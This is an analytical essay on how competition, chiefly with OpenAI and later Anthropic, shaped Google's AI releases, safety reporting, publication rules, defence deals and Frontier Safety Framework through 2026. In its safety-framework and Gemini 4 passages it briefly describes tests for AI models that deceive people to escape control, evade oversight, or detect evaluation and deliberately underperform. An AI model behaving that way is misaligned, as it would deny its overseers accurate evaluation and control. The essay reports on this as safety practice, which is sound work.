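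Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model was no longer "experimental". That label was misleading, because Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

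Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. The card was six or eight pages long, by different counts, and had only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

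On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted eight pages on severe risks, two on other safety tests and half a page on outside testing. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. If Doshi was right that the tests came first, the 34-day delay affected only what the public could check. Nothing in the results suggests that Google should have held the model back, but nobody outside the company could have known that in March.

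On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that the activist group PauseAI published. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their work (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

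Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Its reply was therefore accurate, but the institute's tests cannot have influenced the decision to release the model. Google also named three other testers that it had not named in the card, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

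The Seoul text sets no deadline for public reports, so whether Google broke its promise to publish them depends on how one reads the text. On a narrow reading, Google kept the promise late. Its record on outside testing is harder to defend, because for four months it did not say whether the British institute had taken part. The parliamentarians presumably asked for a timetable because a promise without a date is hard to enforce.

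OpenAI behaved much like Google. It launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same time Google took to publish its first card. It declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a card for it at the end of August.

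Competition in general explains the missing model card better than any single action by OpenAI. When Google announced PaLM in 2022, it published a long paper with a model card, though nobody outside the company could use the model. Google could easily document a model first when the public release came a year later or never. Once it began releasing models to the public on the day it announced them, it had to finish the documentation sooner, and in March 2025 it chose not to wait for the card. But governments asked for such reports in large part because of ChatGPT's success. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have had more time to write the card but would not have publicly promised to write one.

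### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google has since published its cards on time. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published the card the same day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives more information than earlier cards. That month, Google DeepMind also issued a separate report on the model's severe risks, which describes how Google looked for ways the model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and states that any estimate of the resulting harm is highly uncertain. The dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* show that Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8 also had cards by the day of release.

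Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026 and published its model card that day, along with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, covers independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, whether the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Google found that the model was automating parts of that research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

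The growth from 17 pages to more than 90 gives critics specific methods and results to challenge, which they lacked in the first weeks of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only cybersecurity defenders with early access could use Argon before its card came out. A long report can still rest on weak tests, so the added length does not prove that Google became more careful.

Government pressure best explains this improvement. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. In September, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The law took effect in January 2026, six weeks after Gemini 3 Pro came out, so Google acted slightly before it applied. The criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro may have helped too. It is hard to credit OpenAI's example, because OpenAI had also been publishing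 some reports late.

### Limits on publication

Google used to publish most of its AI research, including the transformer, and its rivals built on that research. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers at a meeting in February to stop sharing their work so freely. According to two people who knew about the meeting, Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would publish a discovery only after turning it into a product.

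A month later, OpenAI gave Google another reason to hold back. It left GPT-4's size, design and training data out of the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. Google could no longer expect to learn as much from its main rival's papers as OpenAI had learned from Google's.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers there. The lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One employee said managers had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, GPT-4 in particular. The employee said managers had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation.

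Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing research, and that the changes would preserve its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the lab told the newspaper that the lab still published hundreds of papers a year. The same person denied that the lab blocked work on security flaws, saying it released such work after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. These answers are consistent with most of the report, since a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would help a competitor.

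The effect on safety is mixed. Keeping a new training method secret may slow other developers, but a six-month delay mostly gives Google a head start. Suppressing evidence that Google's model is less safe than a rival's would clearly be a loss to the public, but the claim that Google did this comes from a single employee.

OpenAI is the best explanation for the change in 2023, and the evidence is unusually direct, because Dean reportedly named it as the reason. Just before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani was still proud of Google's openness. But Google was open only as long as nobody used its published research to build a product that threatened it. Any company that did so would probably have provoked the same response. Without OpenAI, Google would have kept publishing for longer, which would have made it easier for another challenger to appear.

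### Weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change in a company blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex world and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google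 applies these standards to its own decisions case by case, whereas the old list had ruled out certain uses in advance.

Fourteen months later, in April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The agreement would have been difficult to reconcile with the old list, but it fits the argument Hassabis and Manyika made in 2025 for helping democratic governments with national security. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

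"Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit because it lets the Pentagon choose the uses, and the Pentagon is part of a government that can change many of the relevant rules. Google would also find it hard to learn how people were using the model on a classified network. This does not show that the Pentagon has used Gemini for a purpose on the old list.

OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google had seen these consequences when it signed.

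OpenAI's influence on Google here was probably small, because Google had been returning to defence work before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing under a contract worth about $1.2 billion. The same year Google sought a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract, which it won in December 2022 alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI did remove its ban on military uses in January 2024, a year before Google did, which made Google's step less conspicuous.

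Google's own interest in government business therefore best explains why it changed its principles, and government demand explains the terms of the 2026 agreement. OpenAI may have affected the timing, because the armed forces wanted chatbots sooner once ChatGPT had shown what they could do. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have kept the wording of its pledge for some years longer, while bidding for contracts that were increasingly hard to reconcile with it. On this subject, Google's conduct is a fairly good comparison for that of Anthropic, which faced the same demand from the same customer and responded differently.

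### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google also copied its rivals' safety practices. In 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers write down in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to release without stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

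The three policies work in much the same way. The developer describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for early signs of it, and adds safeguards before a model gets there. Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists four areas of risk, one of which, AI research itself, matters because a model that speeds up AI development could bring all the other dangers closer. The first versions differed in how often the developer would test and how firmly it promised to stop:

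| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Catastrophic misuse; models acting autonomously | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research |
| Scale | Numbered safety levels for whole models | Four grades, from low to critical, for each risk | Critical capability levels for each risk |
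| Test again after effective computing grows by | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Release nothing graded above "medium" after safeguards, and stop developing anything graded "critical" | Put work on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

"Effective computing" counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of chips. A developer that waits for a sixfold increase before testing could miss a dangerous ability that testing after each doubling would catch. Anthropic and Google also planned to test every three months as further training improved a model, so the difference may have been smaller in practice. Google left itself the most discretion, because it could respond to a warning with more testing instead of a pause, and it aimed to put the framework into practice only by early 2025.

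The order of publication suggests imitation but does not prove it. DeepMind researchers led a May 2023 paper that called for testing models for extreme risks and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the co-authors, so all three labs had some claim to the idea. DeepMind's founders had also wanted independent oversight of advanced AI before OpenAI existed.

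The dates of the first two versions suggest that Google was responding to governments. It published the first version four days before the Seoul summit, where the signatories agreed to have a safety framework in place by the next summit, in Paris. It published the second on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025), and dropped its pledge on weapons the same day. The second version added measures against models that might deceive people to escape their control. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments an important step towards common standards.

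The form of Google's framework therefore seems to have come mainly from Anthropic and METR, and the timing of its publication from government demand. OpenAI influenced Google less directly. Anthropic's founders and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and ChatGPT's popularity helped persuade governments to hold the summits. Without these outside influences, DeepMind would probably still have tested its models for dangerous abilities, but would have had much less reason to publish thresholds that outsiders could hold it to.

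Google has not always followed OpenAI since then. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, but the third version of Google's framework, announced that September, added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, introduces "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these levels covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their seriously undermining human control. Google also raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation, to better protect them from theft by insiders and well-funded criminals.

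*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, welcomes both changes but finds the new governance section thin. Google says that it has assigned responsibilities and set up ways to escalate disagreements, but not who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google's reviewers and senior managers had disagreed like this over Bard. The post also compares the framework unfavourably with Anthropic's, because Anthropic has committed to outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, while Google will involve outsiders "as needed".

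The revision also allows Google, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, to consider which similar models the public can already use and how well their developers have protected them. If a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may also accept its own protection against theft if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

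The reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a capability that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI have put similar provisions in their own policies. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all. For severe risks, Google has in effect written part of how it responds to rivals into its safety policy, and the rule allows a careless rival to make Google less strict.

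## Google's second attempt to catch up, in 2026

In April 2026, the month Google added that provision about rivals to its safety framework, Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that Google DeepMind had to move faster. Anthropic was ahead this time, though Google had led five months earlier, when OpenAI was the company raising the alarm. Because the pressure in 2026 came mainly from Anthropic, Google's conduct that year helps show whether it reacts to OpenAI in particular or to any company that gets ahead.

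### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that his firm briefly ranked a Google model as the smartest in the world. In late November, Altman warned OpenAI's staff to expect "rough vibes". Goldman, citing The Information, writes that Altman declared a code red in a memo on 1 December. He put more of OpenAI's resources into improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including plans for advertising.

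Delaying advertising was a sacrifice for OpenAI, which was spending heavily and hoped to raise another $100 billion. But the delay was short, and in mid-January the company said it would start testing advertisements. ChatGPT was still well ahead in users, with 800 million a week compared with Gemini's 650 million a month, so Altman was presumably worried about how fast Gemini was growing.

The memo also promised a new reasoning model within about a week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 29 days after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned the release for later in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. OpenAI must have trained most of GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3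 appeared, so the alarm can have moved the release date by a few weeks at most.

OpenAI responded much as Google had in 2022. Its leaders raised an alarm and moved people to the threatened product at the expense of other products. OpenAI reacted this way even though it was younger and smaller than Google and had no search business to defend, so Google's haste after ChatGPT is weak evidence about its particular character.

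### Behind in coding

Companies next competed over agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself over many steps, running tools and correcting its mistakes. Anthropic had specialised early with Claude Code, which it first offered in February 2025, and OpenAI had expanded its own tool, Codex. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google went wrong that summer, when it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If that is right, Google's reaction to OpenAI had distracted it from Anthropic's work on coding.

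Cai reports a more mundane explanation in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Two people familiar with Gemini said that a shortage of chips and disagreements among its many project leaders left fewer resources for coding. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since a company short of chips has to choose where to use them, and Google seems to have chosen chat.

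Google began to correct this at the start of 2026 by giving coding more researchers and computing power, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). By April it had also formed a coding strike team under Sebastian Borgeaud, with Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu personally involved. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* says Google formed the team because people inside DeepMind were increasingly convinced that Anthropic's tools were better than Gemini. Anthropic said it wrote almost all its code with AI, while Google's finance chief said Google wrote about half of its code that way.

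In a memo quoted by Android Authority, Brin told staff they had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". He pressed employees to use Google's own agents for multi-step work, and the company tracked usage on a leaderboard. The Information later reported that Google had reorganised the team to try to catch up with Anthropic, turned a short-term group into a formal one, and added tasks such as making presentations.

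Brin's town hall came as Anthropic previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. Google had already been moving resources to coding for months, so the preview can't have started the effort, but it probably made the work more urgent.

Pichai publicly admitted the gap in May. In Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), an interview recorded the day after Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, he said Google's models were at the frontier in some areas but "a bit behind at this moment" in long programming tasks. He thought Google had lacked a popular coding product to supply data on how programmers work. When the hosts asked whether Google was focused enough, he said that the leading labs had all seen an inflection point in coding and "we are all responding to it". Taken literally, this describes a response to a change in the technology, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's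 products had made that change visible, and he had just compared Google with Anthropic. The admission is good evidence because it was against Google's interest. He was also more open about the pressure than in 2023, when he laughed off the phrase "code red".

Brin also told employees that better coding models mattered as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. Many safety researchers fear this because such a system could advance faster than people can oversee it. One of Cai's sources said that Brin used his influence as a founder to direct resources towards self-improving AI. Pichai told Hard Fork that the industry had not reached that point, that a responsible lab approaching it would consult widely outside the company, and that "we all have to avoid race conditions".

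By September, Google said loops of AI agents had helped refine Gemini 3.8 Flash itself. Shao points out that this was a more direct claim than Google had made for earlier models. Google found no significant overall acceleration of its research in its October safety report, but competition with Anthropic had led it to put more effort into the kind of work where its chief executive had warned against racing.

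### The missing flagship

At its developer conference in May, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship, the following month. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines in total. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 16 July that the model was months behind schedule because Google was still trying to improve it, particularly at coding. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, Google changed the training data in late June and found the results disappointing. The Journal reported that Google discarded some versions because they were not enough of an improvement on the cheaper Flash models.

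Some of the delay had other causes. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's interviews with ten current and former employees, who said a Google release has to satisfy many layers of managers and fit into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) adds low morale as a cause, citing half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees. Google was also discussing the model's abilities and industry safety standards with the US government. No source says officials asked Google to wait, and most of the people who explained the delay to reporters pointed to coding.

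Google had refused to release its chatbots in 2020 and 2021 because they might say something false or offensive. In 2026 it withheld a model mainly because the model wasn't good enough to compete. Even a company that cared only about winning might have done the same, so the delay is poor evidence that Google had returned to its earlier caution. It does show that Google would rather break a public promise on timing than release a flagship model it thought was weak.

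Google could also wait, unlike in early 2023, when it had no public chatbot. Its Flash models were selling well. Developers' use of Google's models rose from 16 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute in the first quarter to about 22 billion in the second. In September, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74 per cent of runs on one coding test, but Google's model cost an average of $2.36 a task, compared with $11.84 for Opus. Hill-Smith thought OpenAI and Anthropic almost needed to have the best model to survive, while Google could do very well without it.

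### The August reorganisation

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis attributed the changes to personal ambition and good timing. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two of them had long been discussing a role like Hassabis's new one, and that Dean wanted to try something new.

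Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work" and that the lab was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", though neither memo named a rival or mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro. Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily management, told staff they had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

Three other senior researchers, including Oriol Vinyals, left with Dean to found Discovery Loop, a start-up for research in machine learning and science, with Google as an investor. Vinyals had led Gemini's development with Dean and Noam Shazeer. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June, and in the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had announced that he was joining Anthropic. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Alphabet, whose shares fell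 4 per cent, did not explain what led to the August changes or why they came together.

Reporters put much more weight on the race. Cai interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development and concluded that the reorganisation was part of Google's effort to have the best model. An engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, "their solution is to just do a huge reorg". OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarises a Financial Times report, based on a dozen sources, about control moving from London to California.

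A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. This is hard to accept in full, because the new head works in California, reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Two of Cai's sources also said that several nontechnical teams were moving from DeepMind into the main company.

Some of the August changes had already happened in practice. Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen its model development for more than a year. This makes the memos and the reporting easier to reconcile. Hassabis may have long wanted a different job, and Pichai may have agreed when he did because the flagship was late.

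### Gemini 4

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. It announced Gemini 4 Argon instead, eight weeks after the reorganisation. Google had already said it was training Gemini 4 when Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, so the new structure may have helped finish the model but did not start it. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate.

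At the start of September, Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. After Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, Constantin reported that the model topped the AI rankings. Google regained the lead in less than a year, compared with almost three years after ChatGPT, probably because it already had a single laboratory, a series of models to build on and products to put them in.

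### The two episodes compared

| | 2022–23 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rival | OpenAI | Anthropic, with OpenAI also ahead |
| Where the rival led | A chatbot for the public | Agentic coding |
| Founders | Page and Brin review plans, and Brin works with the engineers | Brin addresses staff and joins the strike team |
| Staff moved to | Bard and other AI products | Coding |
| Reorganisation | Google merges Brain and DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu replaces Hassabis, and some teams move into the main company |
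| The product in doubt | Google launches Bard against its reviewers' advice | Google holds back Gemini 3.5 Pro and never releases it |

Google made the same moves both times, although the rival and the product were different. It seems to respond to whoever is ahead in a field it wants to lead, so another company with a success like ChatGPT's could probably have provoked much the same response in 2022.

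Google reacted to ChatGPT within two weeks, but it took about ten months from the first release of Claude Code to shift resources towards coding. ChatGPT threatened Google's search revenue, whereas a better coding tool put much less of its income at risk. Google had also ignored GPT-3 and Character.AI. A rival's technical lead seems to hurry Google only when it also threatens the main business or, as in 2026, embarrasses the company.

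The comparison is limited evidence of how Google would have acted without OpenAI, because OpenAI was still competing with Google in 2026, in coding as well as chat, and nobody can neatly separate its pressure on Google from Anthropic's. Anthropic itself would probably not have existed without OpenAI.

Google had also changed since ChatGPT surprised it. Brin was working with the engineers again, largely because of the first code red, and by 2026 Google routinely released new models to the public. In 2021, when its founders were absent and it had two separate laboratories, Google might have taken far longer to respond to Anthropic.

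Chinese developers had weaker ties to OpenAI, though they too sped up after ChatGPT. Cai writes that their cheap models had helped put Google on the defensive by the summer of 2026, and that Google's leaders promoted Gemini's low cost at the May conference more than its performance. The emphasis on cost could have been a response to the Chinese models, or the best case Google could make for a product that was behind.

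## How far the record points to a Google without OpenAI

If Google responds to whichever company gets ahead in a field it cares about, its history without OpenAI depends on whether another company would have got ahead, and how soon. "Without OpenAI" can mean at least three things:

- OpenAI exists but does not release ChatGPT in November 2022.
- Nobody founds OpenAI, so Anthropic does not exist either, at least in its present form.
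- Google has no serious rival in AI at all.

The first of these histories is enough to judge the decision to release ChatGPT, but judging whether safety-focused labs as a group have done good requires the history without OpenAI. The history without any rival is the furthest from what happened, though it comes closest to showing what Google would have chosen for itself.

### If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back

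If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would probably have launched something similar within about four months. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, bases its account on four people familiar with the matter. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and he told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later.

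These sources are anonymous, and they were recalling events more than three years old while the two companies were competing to go public first. But the March plan is easy to believe, because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, 104 days after ChatGPT. If Google had reacted to a March launch as quickly as it reacted to ChatGPT, Bard would have opened in early July 2023.

Google could have kept its old standard through the winter, and perhaps shown a third version of AI Test Kitchen at its May conference. But the shock might also have been greater, because the public's first popular chatbot would have run on a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT did, and Microsoft could have put the same technology into Bing at about the same time. On the other hand, a chatbot that OpenAI charged for would have spread more slowly than a free one. Either way, it seems very likely that Google would have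 declared a code red in 2023.

Anthropic could in principle have released Claude before ChatGPT. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in the summer of 2022 Dario Amodei had a newly trained chatbot far more powerful than anything he had seen. Releasing it could have made Anthropic, then a company of roughly 50 people, rich and famous, but he worried about the consequences. On a 2026 podcast, NDTV reports, he said an early release could have pushed other companies to race and to launch models without proper safety checks. This account is favorable to Anthropic, but the company did hold Claude back until after ChatGPT and gave up a commercial lead by doing so. It would probably have kept waiting through the winter if OpenAI had waited too.

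If the Reuters account is right, holding Claude back did not prevent the race Amodei feared, because a rival learned that Claude existed. Rumours about Claude seem to have brought ChatGPT's launch forward, and ChatGPT then hurried Google. Some of the haste in Google's launch of Bard may therefore be due to Anthropic, but only as much as would have been avoided had ChatGPT launched three or four months later. This makes it harder to judge Anthropic by comparing it with Google, even though OpenAI would have existed without Anthropic.

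### If nobody had founded OpenAI

Several other companies had a chatbot in 2022 or wanted one. The table shows how much each depended on OpenAI.

| Possible trigger | Position in late 2022 | Dependence on OpenAI | Likely effect on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Trained but not released | Former OpenAI researchers founded the company | Strong, if Claude became popular |
| Character.AI | In public testing since September | Slight; its founders came from Google | Weak, because people used it for entertainment |
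| Meta's BlenderBot and Galactica | BlenderBot public; Galactica withdrawn | Slight | Weak, and perhaps a warning against launching |
| A chatbot in Microsoft's Bing | In preparation by January 2023 | Ran on OpenAI's technology | Strong, if Microsoft could find another good model |

The two candidates most likely to alarm Google also depended most on OpenAI. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daily Sabah describes him as one of the people responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, some of his colleagues and he might have founded another company, while others might have joined Google or, in Ilya Sutskever's case, stayed there. Google might then have built large models sooner, since Shazeer would have had more allies when he argued for scale. More colleagues might also have sided with him when executives refused to release the result.

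Microsoft had the money and the motive to challenge Google, but it took more than three years to do so even with a leading laboratory as its partner. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and presented its new Bing in February 2023. If Microsoft had needed to build its own laboratory or find a less advanced partner, it would probably have taken longer.

Meta did release its chatbots, and the public's reaction gave Google little reason to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that BlenderBot made racist comments in August 2022, but Meta defended it and left it up. In November Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because critics said its summaries of scientific research were inaccurate and sometimes biased. In 2016 Microsoft had taken down its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after trolls got it to praise Hitler and call for a race war.

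ChatGPT also made things up, and people liked it anyway. A Google employee who worked in AI told the newspaper that OpenAI seemed newer than the established companies and had "fewer sins to pay for". That explanation is incomplete, because ChatGPT was also a better product, and inaccuracy matters more in a tool for scientists than in one used for casual writing. But if it is even partly right, Google needed to see a chatbot from a young company succeed. Without OpenAI, the most recent example Google's executives had at the end of 2022 would have been Meta withdrawing Galactica.

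Before ChatGPT, a start-up offering to answer the questions people usually put to Google would have struggled to raise the hundreds of millions of dollars it needed. In its brief in the search case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) cites the trial court's finding that Google's control of distribution made search a "no fly zone" for venture capital. OpenAI raised money anyway because its backers were paying for progress towards AGI, and Microsoft had its own reasons to want a rival to Google. Investors put large sums into other AI companies only after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product.

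Without OpenAI, some company would probably still have had a hit chatbot by about 2026, because anyone could read the transformer paper, computing kept getting cheaper, and Google could not keep all of its researchers. A hit before the end of 2023 seems much less likely, perhaps one chance in four. Nobody can calculate these odds, and the guess about 2023 depends heavily on whether the people who built GPT-3 would have found another employer willing to pay for that work.

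### If Google had faced no serious rival

The search case contains the best evidence of how Google behaves when its users have no real alternative. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He described a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. He wrote that only a company with monopoly power could change its product, as Google did, without worrying that users might leave.

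Google did not let search decay. In his remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) found that Google's contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks had kept it free of genuine competition for more than ten years. He also repeated his earlier finding that Google had "innovated consistently" and built the industry's best search engine. Without that competition, Google could serve its users worse, and it did so selectively. It could also raise the price of its text ads with little fear of losing advertisers.

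A company without rivals loses little by delaying a product or releasing a bad one, so it has less reason to hurry or to be careful. A Google with no rivals might therefore have launched its chatbot late and still with serious faults. Even after Google had tested AI Overviews with volunteers for a year, the product recommended putting glue on pizza.

A Google without OpenAI would probably have been careful with chatbots, because their failures are easier to notice than a decline in search quality. Most users have nothing to compare search results with and may not notice when they get slightly worse, but users share screenshots when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example about landing a plane. Google's executives feared that kind of embarrassment in 2020 and 2021, when they had no competing chatbot to lose users to, so at least part of their caution did not depend on competition.

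Mehta's second ruling also discusses generative AI (systems that produce new material, such as chatbots and image generators) as competition for search. At the first trial, in autumn 2023, no witness testified that generative AI products posed a near-term threat to search engines. Google had been alarmed about ChatGPT less than a year earlier, and such testimony would have helped its defence, since a company with dangerous new rivals looks less like a monopolist. ChatGPT did arrive late in the case, which the two sides had been preparing since 2020. Still, the lack of such testimony suggests that the code red was a response to what chatbots might one day do to search, and that Google had not yet seen many users leave.

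Attitudes had changed by the remedies hearing in 2025, where the first witness described generative AI as an emerging competitor. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent since it introduced AI Overviews. People were also still using search engines for commercial queries, such as product searches, which are the ones advertisers pay for.

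Mehta called the market for generative AI highly competitive, with many new entrants, but most of the use went to ChatGPT. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app about 140 million. Its estimates for Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity add up to about 355 million, which gives ChatGPT roughly 77 per cent of the queries to these five rivals. Without ChatGPT, some of its users would have gone to other chatbots, but only if another company had first made chatbots popular. A Google without OpenAI could therefore have had several competitors in 2025 and still faced little pressure from them.

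#### The appeal

Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying companies such as Apple to feature its search engine. One of his aims was to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over into generative AI.

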